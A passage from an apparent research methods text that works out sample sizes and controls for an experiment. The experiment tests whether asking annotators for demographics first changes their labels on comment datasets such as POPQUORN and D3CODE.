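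If everyone rates the same 50 comments and people differ as much as they did in POPQUORN, these numbers fall to about 415 and 1,660 people per group. Even the larger trial would need fewer people than D3CODE recruited, although each D3CODE rater judged fewer comments.

A project could also add the trial to an experiment it was already running. At almost no extra cost, Kern and colleagues could have randomly assigned half of the people in each of their five screen designs to fill in the demographic form first. With about 458 people per placement, they would have had a reasonable chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in the average, but not a difference of that size between women and men.

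The result would be easier to interpret if some annotators started with a form of the same length about something neutral, such as their commute, because filling in any form might affect how carefully people work. The annotation task itself also shouldn't ask about identity, which it did in the comparison group of Munir and colleagues. Researchers should sort people into women and men using the platform's existing records, since where the question appears may affect whether people answer it. They should also count how many people leave after seeing the form, because losing those annotators can change the average label without changing anyone's judgment.
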